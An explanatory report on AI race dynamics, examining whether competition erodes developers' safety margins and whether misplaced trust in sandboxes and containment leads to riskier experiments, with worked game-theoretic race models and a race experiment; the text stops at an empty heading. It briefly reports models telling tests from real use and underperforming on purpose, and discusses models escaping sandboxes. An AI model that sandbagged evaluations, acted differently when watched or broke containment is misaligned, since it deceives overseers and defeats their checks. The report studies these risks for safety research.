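# Safety and speed in the AI race, and false confidence in containment

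## The two claims and what would count as evidence

An AI race is a competition between companies or states in which the first to build a more capable system gains a large reward. The leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose models that write text and software, operate computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Each company also does safety work on its models before releasing them, which takes time that a rival can use to get ahead.

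The first claim is that competition leads AI developers to take fewer precautions than they would without competitors. The second is that people who trust containment may run risks that they would refuse without it. Containment here means any measure that limits what an AI system can reach or who can use it. Both claims are about causes, and a company's conduct alone is rarely enough to settle them. For example, a developer may shorten a test because a rival is about to launch, or because it has found a quicker way to run the test.

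### What developers race for

The most direct reward is money, because a company with the best model can win customers from its competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of insurance for AI developers, adds that the owners and managers of AI start-ups probably feel pressure to survive as well as to dominate the market, however high their valuations. Governments also have a stake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes states that increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important. Such states may hesitate to impose safety measures if they expect other countries not to.

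Some haste would remain even without rivals, because investors prefer profits now to profits later and much of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), one of several formal models of the race, separates these motives from the competition for the prize.

### Safety work and why it takes time

Leading developers set out much of their safety work in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve developers have published one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these documents change, describes their common form as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a model has crossed one, and a consequence if it has. A framework may also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if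 required protections are not ready.

Capability tests measure, for example, how far a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low. However, passing them does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability.

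Outside testers can catch what a developer's own staff miss, if the developer gives them access and time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers. The argument was presented as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reviewers found important gaps, which they attributed to the state of the field and did not consider unique to the company.

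Safeguards are protections that act on a model's behaviour or use, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's safety framework, gave a personal account of the company's work on one set of filters, meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Staff had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap and fast to run, and update them. They also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partner companies ran the same filters. Much of this work depended on people in different departments who had other priorities.

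Security can slow development even more. It is often mainly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, which a thief could copy. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect them against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development or restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar.

### Competition and the safety margin

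A developer's safety margin is the precaution it takes beyond what it estimates is necessary. Suppose a developer thinks four weeks of testing would be enough but spends six. If the model needs five weeks, the two-week margin covers the error. If the developer had cut testing to four weeks to match a rival's launch, it would have released the model with one week too little testing, even though it followed its own best estimate.

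The first claim is that competition shrinks this margin. Bengio and colleagues reason that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Every developer might prefer that all of them test for longer, and still gain nothing by being the only one to do so. Game theorists would call the resulting rush a Nash equilibrium, because no developer gains by changing only its own choice. A rival's conduct can also directly affect a developer's safety judgement. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), OpenAI's framework makes the company's risk assessment depend partly on what other developers do, through "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what is already there.

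Competition does not always work this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI risks could develop, points out that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome. It also says that competition usually acts through something else, such as how long an evaluation lasts or when a release happens, and concludes that researchers have to establish the effect in each setting. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, likewise class race dynamics as an amplifier that makes other risks more likely and more severe.

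Experts nevertheless rank competition near the top of AI risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each of 24 risks, participants who claimed relevant expertise assigned probabilities, totalling 100%, to five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

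The experts gave competitive dynamics a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of these dynamics causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments carried on as before, and at about 7% with pragmatic and cost-effective countermeasures.

Only 68 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in this risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that subject specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. They also left the countermeasures almost undefined, so respondents may have had different policies in mind. The percentages are better read as a measure of concern than as a forecast. They apply to the race as a whole, so they are not evidence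 that it changed any one company's decision.

### Trust in containment

Containment is like a fence that keeps a dog in the garden, while safeguards are like training the dog not to bite. The fence doesn't make the dog gentler, so if someone leaves the gate open, only the training protects the postman.

To test whether a model can break into computers, a developer has to let it try, and trained refusals would spoil the measurement. The developer therefore relies on a sandbox, a computing environment designed to isolate the model from the internet and other systems. But anyone can reach a chatbot sold to the public, so its developer depends on safeguards such as filters. Companies often use the word "safeguards" more loosely. Anthropic, for example, also applies it to measures against the theft of model weights. This report counts those measures as containment because they limit who can use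 the model.

Containment can also mean limiting which customers get access to a model, or keeping the model inside the company. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can also use it. Keeping a model internal-only prevents outsiders from using it, but the model may still have access to the company's own code and computers.

The second claim is that trust in such measures leads people to take risks they would otherwise refuse. This is called risk compensation, and it can be reasonable. For example, a laboratory that handles a dangerous virus only behind sealed doors is using the doors as it should. Risk compensation becomes a mistake when the protection is weaker than people believe.

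A hypothetical company refuses any experiment with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident. One proposed experiment has a 1 in 100 chance without containment, so the company would not run it in the open. Its engineers believe their sandbox fails once in 1,000 uses, which would put the risk at 1 in 100,000, so the company goes ahead. If the sandbox really fails once in ten uses, the true risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times the company's limit. Although the sandbox works nine times out of ten, the company is in more danger than it would be with no sandbox, because without one it would not have run the experiment.

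### How haste can feed misplaced trust

Both claims apply when someone judges whether a protection is good enough. Deciding that it is lets the work continue, so a developer in a hurry has a motive to reach that conclusion.

Anthropic has described this kind of pressure on its own risk assessments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, summarises the company's argument that its older framework created perverse incentives. Declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Karnofsky similarly wrote of "distortive pressure" on the company's risk assessment. These admissions carry more weight because they are embarrassing, but they also helped justify a policy change the company wanted. They concern thresholds, so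 applying them to containment is an inference. It seems a modest one, since a developer that finds its sandbox secure enough for tomorrow's test also avoids a delay.

People under this pressure may be acting in good faith. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI companies an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan drew from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Normalization of deviance occurs when people come to see a breach of safety norms as normal because no disaster follows. Engineers had documented erosion of the shuttle's O-ring seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Schedule pressure also reversed the burden of proof, until those who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The people who authorised *Challenger*'s final launch believed it was safe.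 People can easily make the same error with a sandbox, because a hundred tests without an escape show little about the next test if the next model is better at finding a way out.

Rivalry played a clearer role at Boeing. According to Barkett and colleagues, the company answered Airbus's new A320neo by modifying the existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. It then gave a piece of flight-control software more and more authority, judging each change acceptable. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Barkett and colleagues chose only well-documented failures, so their cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster.

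One participant in the study by Saeri and colleagues expected firms to release models even when they understood internally that great harm was probable. Better information might correct a company's sincere mistake about a risk, but it would do little if the company already understood the risk and had accepted it.

### Judging a particular decision

Four questions help to establish whether competition or misplaced trust lay behind a decision:

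1. What did the company decide?
2. What did the people who made the decision believe at the time?
3. What would they probably have done without the rival, or without the containment?
4. Which other explanations fit the same facts?

People in a company often hold different beliefs, even when we say that the company "believed" something. According to Karnofsky, some people thought that Anthropic's security standard was meant to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, while others thought that it set a less demanding goal. Both groups could have called the weights secure and meant different things. Records made before a decision are better evidence than explanations given afterwards, because a company that has relaxed a rule may find it convenient to blame its rivals, and one whose sandbox has failed may prefer to call it an honest mistake.

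Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rival, so the evidence has to be indirect. If a company drops a planned test just after a competitor announces a launch, that gives some support to the first claim, and an internal message that names the competitor gives more. The most useful evidence for the second claim is how the same people treated the same activity when they knew the system was online. If they refused it or added precautions, their trust in the sandbox is probably why they went ahead without them. If they would have run it anyway, that trust didn't affect their decision, however badly the sandbox failed.

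Ordinary error is the simplest of the other explanations, because an unhurried engineer can also get a network setting wrong. A developer may also drop a precaution after finding that it did no good. Or automated tools may now cover in a week what once took a month of testing, in which case a shorter test need not mean a smaller safety margin.

The revisions of the safety frameworks show how hard it can be to choose between such explanations. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Competition could produce that pattern, but so could developers who promised too much when they knew little and later corrected themselves. The companies' own accounts often don't help. By a strict standard, they failed to identify 64% of the material changes, and they left out weakenings (70%) more often than strengthenings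 (52%). Zhu relied heavily on an AI model to classify the changes, and only Zhu checked the results by hand, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

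## Mathematical models of racing and safety

Researchers use mathematical models to calculate how an imaginary company would behave with and without rivals. They write down what each company wants and knows, work out the Nash equilibrium, then add a competitor and work it out again. The results apply to real companies only as far as those companies resemble the imaginary ones, and people in a race may not calculate like this at all.

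### A race between n teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race that economists still use as a point of comparison. It has five ingredients:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), and every value in that range is equally likely.
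- s is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- c − s is the team's score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another team.

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. A team therefore doesn't care whose AI succeeds if e is 0, while a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if e is 1.

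μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score. If μ is 10, two teams differ in capability by more than three points on average, so the extra point is seldom enough to close that gap, whereas if μ is 0.1 it always is.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Under this assumption, all n teams face the same decision, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

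If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, some of its narrow defeats become victories, and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. This increase doesn't depend on the number of teams, because a larger field has more close finishes but any one team is less likely to be in them. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra victory gains it se, and the expected gain from the cut is εse/μ.

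The cut also has a cost. In the races that the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The team wins those races with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en).

This applies when μ is below en. For larger μ the teams take full precautions, because s can't exceed 1.

With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the risk is 80%. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win. Each team therefore has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same.

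Every team would do better if all of them took full precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper on promises by AI companies to share extremely large profits, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff in this race. For two teams with e = 1, each team's payoff is 0.5 if both take full precautions and 0.25 in equilibrium. But if only one team returned to full precautions, it would win just one race in eight, reducing its payoff to 0.125.

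### What the teams know about each other

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins. How careful it can be depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can draw level only by cutting its safety to s − Δ, which is its chance of success if it wins. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to compete if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1.

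A leader with a close rival therefore takes large risks. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1). If e = 1 and μ = 1, the average safety level is 1/3 for two teams (a risk of about 67%) and 1/6 for five (about 83%).

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, x. It wins if the other n − 1 teams are all weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Try a rule in which safety is proportional to capability, s = kx. Scores are then (1 − k)x, so a team that cuts its safety by ε can beat teams up to ε/(1 − k) more capable than itself. Its chance of winning rises by (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/μⁿ⁻¹ times ε/(1 − k), and each extra win is worth se, or kxe. The cost of the cut is ε(x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the gain equal to the cost leaves (n − 1)ke = 1 − k, and so

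s = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the greatest risks, since they seldom win and have little to lose.

The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity and capability range | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
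| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Lower enmity between teams (e) and a wider range of capability (μ) also reduce the risk. Going from two teams to five usually raises the risk, but lowers it slightly when e = 0.5, μ = 4 and teams know only their own capability.

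Armstrong and colleagues explain this exception by pointing out that only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. However, the full calculation shows that teams cut corners below a capability of 1.5 in a race of two and below 3 in a race of five. The winner comes from the corner-cutting group more often with five teams (24% of races) than with two (14%). But when a corner-cutting team wins a race of five, it is usually near the top of that group, where teams cut very little. Its AI causes a disaster one time in six on average, compared with one time in three in a race of two. The overall chance of disaster is therefore 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

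At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already close to 5%. The exception is therefore a poor argument for encouraging more competitors.

### Firms that race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share of that total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

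The expected value of achieving AGI also turns from positive to negative for a firm when the number of firms exceeds a critical value, but firms still race. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose that AGI has a 60% chance of success, which is worth 10 to the winner, and a 40% chance of catastrophe, in which every firm loses 30. Even a firm that was certain to win would expect 6 − 12 = −6. If five equal firms race, each expects 1.2 − 12 = −10.8. A firm that drops out while the others carry on at the same risk expects −12, so each firm stays in, even though all five would prefer that nobody raced.

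This may explain why executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, though they could also do so because they think their own company is the safest. Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that a firm may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because such rules would relieve it of the pressure to keep pace.

Giving each firm more money and computing power always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, the extra resources may make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work. Above the critical number of firms, this effect reverses. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry.

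### Firms that can pause

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to their rivals. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

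A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. The firms can race, or they can "pace" by advancing together at g, the fastest speed that safety allows.

The simplest version has a constant hazard λ, the rate at which disaster strikes once capability is ahead of safety. Two comparisons then determine what happens:

- If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is smaller than this, racing pays better even after allowing for the danger, and permanent pacing isn't an equilibrium.
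- If a rival is going to race regardless, a leader that slows to speed g gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because the rival keeps advancing. Racing by both firms remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds this larger amount.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both is not. Between the two, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a risk equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races gets 0.3448 from racing at once and 0.3396 from slowing until the rival catches up and then racing.

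Restraint is therefore easier when the technology is more dangerous, when firms are patient, and when safety knowledge grows quickly. But a firm that is too far ahead of safety knowledge may never stop, because it would have to wait too long and its existing systems would remain dangerous until safety knowledge caught up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a rival sees a firm's new capabilities only when the firm deploys them, after a delay L, the firm can race unnoticed and build a lead of (1 − g)L. With g = 1/2 and a six-month delay, that lead equals three months of work at full speed. Pacing fails below the lower limit and can survive above the upper limit, however long the delay. Between the limits, it lasts only if the delay is short enough for the threat of a renewed race to deter cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten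 the delay.

### Releasing early, or waiting for a rival to go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that, unlike those in the models above, don't know at first how dangerous their technology is. Each firm can release its product immediately, or test it for one period and then decide whether to release it. A safe product earns 1 per period while it has no competitor. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays L in liability and then withdraws it. Release always reveals whether a product is safe, but a test may miss the danger. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when its rival enters.

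If there is a 30% chance that the products are unsafe, the liability is 2.5 and the tests are perfect, immediate release has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 × 2.5 = −0.05 in the first period. Waiting costs nothing and the tests will show whether the products are safe, so the firms' combined profit would be highest if both waited.

Being first has its own reward, though, equal to the chance that both products are safe times k − 1/2. (This counts the second period as heavily as the first.) Let the two products be either both safe or both unsafe, so that this chance is 70%:

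- If the first firm keeps 60% of the market, the reward is 0.07. This exceeds the expected loss of 0.05, so both firms release early whatever they expect the other to do.
- If it keeps 55%, the reward is 0.035, which isn't enough to justify going first alone. But if the rival releases too, the firms split the market and the expected loss, leaving each with a loss of only 0.025. Both may wait, or both may rush because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute the rush to FOMO, the fear of missing out.
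- If it keeps 53%, the reward is 0.021 and both firms wait.

Similar technology makes the rush more likely. If the two risks were independent, the chance that both products were safe would fall to 49%. The reward for keeping 60% of the market would then be 0.049, and neither firm would have a reason to go first alone.

Poor tests can have the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 40% chance that both products are unsafe, tests catch only 65% of unsafe products, and the first firm again keeps 60% of the market. If both firms release at once, each expects to earn 0.10. If both wait, each expects only about 0.01. If just one releases, it expects to lose 0.04, while the firm that waits expects to earn 0.24 because it learns from its rival's experience. Each firm therefore does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait.

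Choi and colleagues call this outcome "insufficient entry", which is accurate from the firms' point of view. The public may see it differently, since early release would also expose people outside the companies to harm. When that harm is large, it is usually best for society if both firms wait. The value of learning by release also depends on the firm being able to withdraw the product before it causes a disaster that can't be reversed.

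### How much of the haste comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan works out how much of a company's haste comes from each of three motives: impatience for profits, disregard for risks to others, and the wish to beat its rivals. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N companies chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys every company's future profits.

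Gan asks when a company would accept one more month of delay if that month reduces the total hazard by V. If all companies follow a common rule, they arrive together, so the delay gives nobody an advantage. Each company loses only a month's interest, r, and accepts the delay if V is at least r.

A company that chooses alone makes a different calculation. It carries 1/N of the hazard that its own speed creates, so it values the safety from an extra month at only V/N. Its own delay costs it r in interest and also reduces its chance of winning the prize. That second cost is κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Multiplying both sides by N gives the level that V must reach:

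V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three companies, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the company demands a reduction of about 8.3% a month, 33 times as much as under a common rule. Interest accounts for 0.25 points, the hazard that falls on other companies for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5. The effects on speed and risk are large:

| What drives the companies | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
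|---|---|---|---|
| All three motives | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest, with each company bearing all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but others still bear part of the hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of those points, or 91%. But if companies first have to bear all the hazard they create, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39%. The order matters because the two motives multiply each other, so a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger is more easily tempted by a prize. The contest's share averages 65% over the two orders.

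These figures depend on assumptions rather than measurements of the real race. The 75% starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the companies in the model would spend half their computing power on research. Interest and shared hazard are far too weak to produce that much haste, so the rest had to come from the contest. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%. The calculation makes it plausible that rivalry matters a lot, but it can't show that rivalry explains most of what companies do.

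The comparison between acting alone and acting together depends less on what share is assigned to each motive. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about leadership by example, because rivals in their model slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution. The rivals in Gan's model also slow down when one company holds back a lot, but not by enough. If the prize were smaller, slight restraint by one company could even make its rivals speed up.

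In Gan's main calculation, the risk rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four. This calculation holds the industry's total hazard constant at a given level of research. If each extra company instead adds its own hazard, competitive pressure is greatest with three companies and then declines. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, up to five companies, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

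### Whether openness helps

In Armstrong's model, teams are safest when they know nothing about each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to see each other's progress in order to hold back. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use the information only to judge how much safety to give up. Firms that can change speed later can also use it to catch a rival that breaks an informal agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to an industry that releases several AI models a year, so Armstrong's result is a weak argument for secrecy.

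Publishing the research itself would go further. If every company released its findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and Gan finds that the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual publication falls well short of that because companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### If safety does not always cost speed

In Armstrong's model, teams lose a point of score for each point of safety. Rinehart (2026) argues in the opinion article *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools, which help make a model behave as its developer intends. Customers may prefer such a model, in which case some safety work helps a company win.

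Suppose that each point of safety lowers a team's score by only a fraction q of a point. Cutting safety by ε then improves a team's chance of winning by qε/μ, and the equilibrium without information becomes s = μ/(qen). With q = 1/2, e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams take full precautions, and the risk with five teams falls from 80% to 60%. If safety doesn't lower a team's score, or raises it, all teams take full precautions.

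But q probably differs from one precaution to another. Customers quickly notice when a model makes mistakes in their accounts, but they can't easily tell whether its developer spent another month testing for a rare catastrophe. Competition could therefore make models more reliable and still reduce testing for rare catastrophes, so Rinehart's observation and Armstrong's result may both be right.

The results of Fudenberg and Koh and of Gan both rely on the assumption that waiting makes development safer. They don't require companies to divert effort from safety, since safety knowledge grows by itself in Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan fixes each company's safety effort at 5% of its computing power. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race to AGI, also has safety rise with research time, though with diminishing returns. If waiting didn't improve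 safety, a longer takeoff in Gan's model would only add months of exposure, and even companies under a common rule would have no reason to slow down.

### If a disaster does not hurt everyone alike

In Armstrong's model, every team gets zero after a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), participants who skip safety procedures move faster and save money, but they risk a setback that wipes out only their own gains. Such a setback resembles a product failure that ruins one company more than it resembles a loss of control over AI.

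Suppose that in Armstrong's race a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, while every other team still gets 1 − e. Winning is then worth s − (1 − e) more than losing, and the equilibrium without information is s = 1 − e + μ/n, up to a maximum of 1. For five teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 30%, because teams gamble less on winning when losing is more attractive. The pressure to cut safety remains, but it is weaker except at maximum enmity (e = 1), where nothing changes because losing is worth nothing either way.

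Other results depend much more on the disaster being shared. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms race at a loss because they can't avoid a catastrophe by staying out. If it hit only the winner, each of the five firms in the example above would expect to lose 1.2 by competing and nothing by leaving, so they would leave. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have a similar reason to hold back together, since a disaster caused by either would end the profits of both. In Gan's model, companies that bear the whole hazard they create still race, but the chance of catastrophe is 33% instead of 75%.

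Much of the harm would fall on people outside the firms, and the firms in these models mostly ignore that harm. Choi and colleagues propose setting liability so that a firm weighs harm against profit in the same proportion as society weighs harm against benefit. That would correct the incentives of a single firm, or of firms acting together, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of being first.

### If firms misjudge the risk

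In Armstrong's model, each team knows exactly how likely its own AI and its rivals' AIs are to cause a disaster. Real developers, however, may each believe they are more careful than the others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes three cases in which an actor justified going faster by its belief that it was better at safety.

Suppose that each team thinks a rival's AI would succeed only a fraction q as often as its own, even with the same precautions. It then values winning over losing at s − qs(1 − e) instead of se, which has the same effect as raising enmity from e to 1 − q(1 − e). If two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1 each think the other is 80% as reliable, their effective enmity rises to 0.6. They would otherwise take full precautions, but now they run a 17% risk of disaster. Distrust can start a race even among teams that don't care who wins. If five such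 teams each think their rivals are half as reliable as themselves, the risk is 60%.

Uncertainty that firms recognise has more varied effects. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe product increases, firms first rush, then wait for each other, and finally reach a point where even firms acting together would hold back. A race to the bottom therefore still occurs in their model, but only over part of this range of risk.

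Firms that unknowingly underestimate the hazard can race when they don't need to. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with limits of 0.5 and 1, suppose the true hazard is 0.8 but both firms think it is 0.4. They race because they think lasting restraint is impossible, although at the true hazard they could have kept to a safe pace. Misplaced trust in containment could cause the same mistake by making the hazard seem smaller than it is. Correcting the mistake would make restraint possible but wouldn't guarantee it, because racing is also an equilibrium at 0.8.

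## An experiment on who takes risks in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how real people behave in such a race. Paid volunteers raced each other online in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, they chose either Safe development or Unsafe development, which was faster but could make the winner lose everything. The maximum risk of that loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

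Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them before they collected data, and these hypotheses failed. People didn't choose Unsafe any less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The finding in the paper's title comes from later exploratory analyses. Such findings are weaker evidence because researchers can search the same data for many patterns, and some will appear by chance.

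### The rules and an imagined match

A Safe choice moves a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Players also earn units each round. If both choose Safe, they get 1 unit each, and if both choose Unsafe, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From round five onwards, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a match lasts nine rounds on average. At the end, the player with more steps wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each.

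At the end of the race, a winner or tied player may suffer a setback and lose everything they earned in the race. Their risk of a setback is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe. The loser faces no such risk and keeps the payments from each round.

In this imagined match between Anna and Ben, the maximum risk is 60% and the race ends after six rounds:

| Round | Anna | Ben | Steps (Anna, Ben) | Earnings so far (Anna, Ben) | Risk of a setback (Anna, Ben) |
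|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5, 1 | 2.4, 0.6 | 60%, 0% |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2.5, 2.5 | 3.0, 3.0 | 30%, 30% |
| 3 | Safe | Safe | 3.5, 3.5 | 4.0, 4.0 | 20%, 20% |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 4.5, 5 | 4.6, 6.4 | 15%, 30% |
| 5 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 6, 6.5 | 6.6, 8.4 | 24%, 36% |
| 6 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 7.5, 8 | 8.6, 10.4 | 30%, 40% |

Ben wins and has 110.4 units, but he has a 40% chance of losing them all, so his expected payoff is 66.2 units. Anna keeps her 8.6 units, about 17p.

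Suppose both had known that round 6 was the last. Anna was half a step behind, so she would have lost by choosing Safe, whatever Ben did. If Ben chose Safe, choosing Unsafe would have given her a tie with an expected payoff of 41.3 units, compared with 7.6 for Safe. If Ben chose Unsafe, she would have lost either way, but choosing Unsafe would have earned her 8.6 instead of 7.2, and she would have faced no setback.

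Ben's best choice depended on Anna's. If she chose Safe, he could expect 76.6 from Safe and 66.5 from Unsafe. If she chose Unsafe, he could expect 41.3 from Safe, because they would tie, and 66.2 from Unsafe. Anna, who was behind, therefore had a reason to take the risk whatever Ben chose, while Ben had one only if he expected her to take it.

### The planned tests

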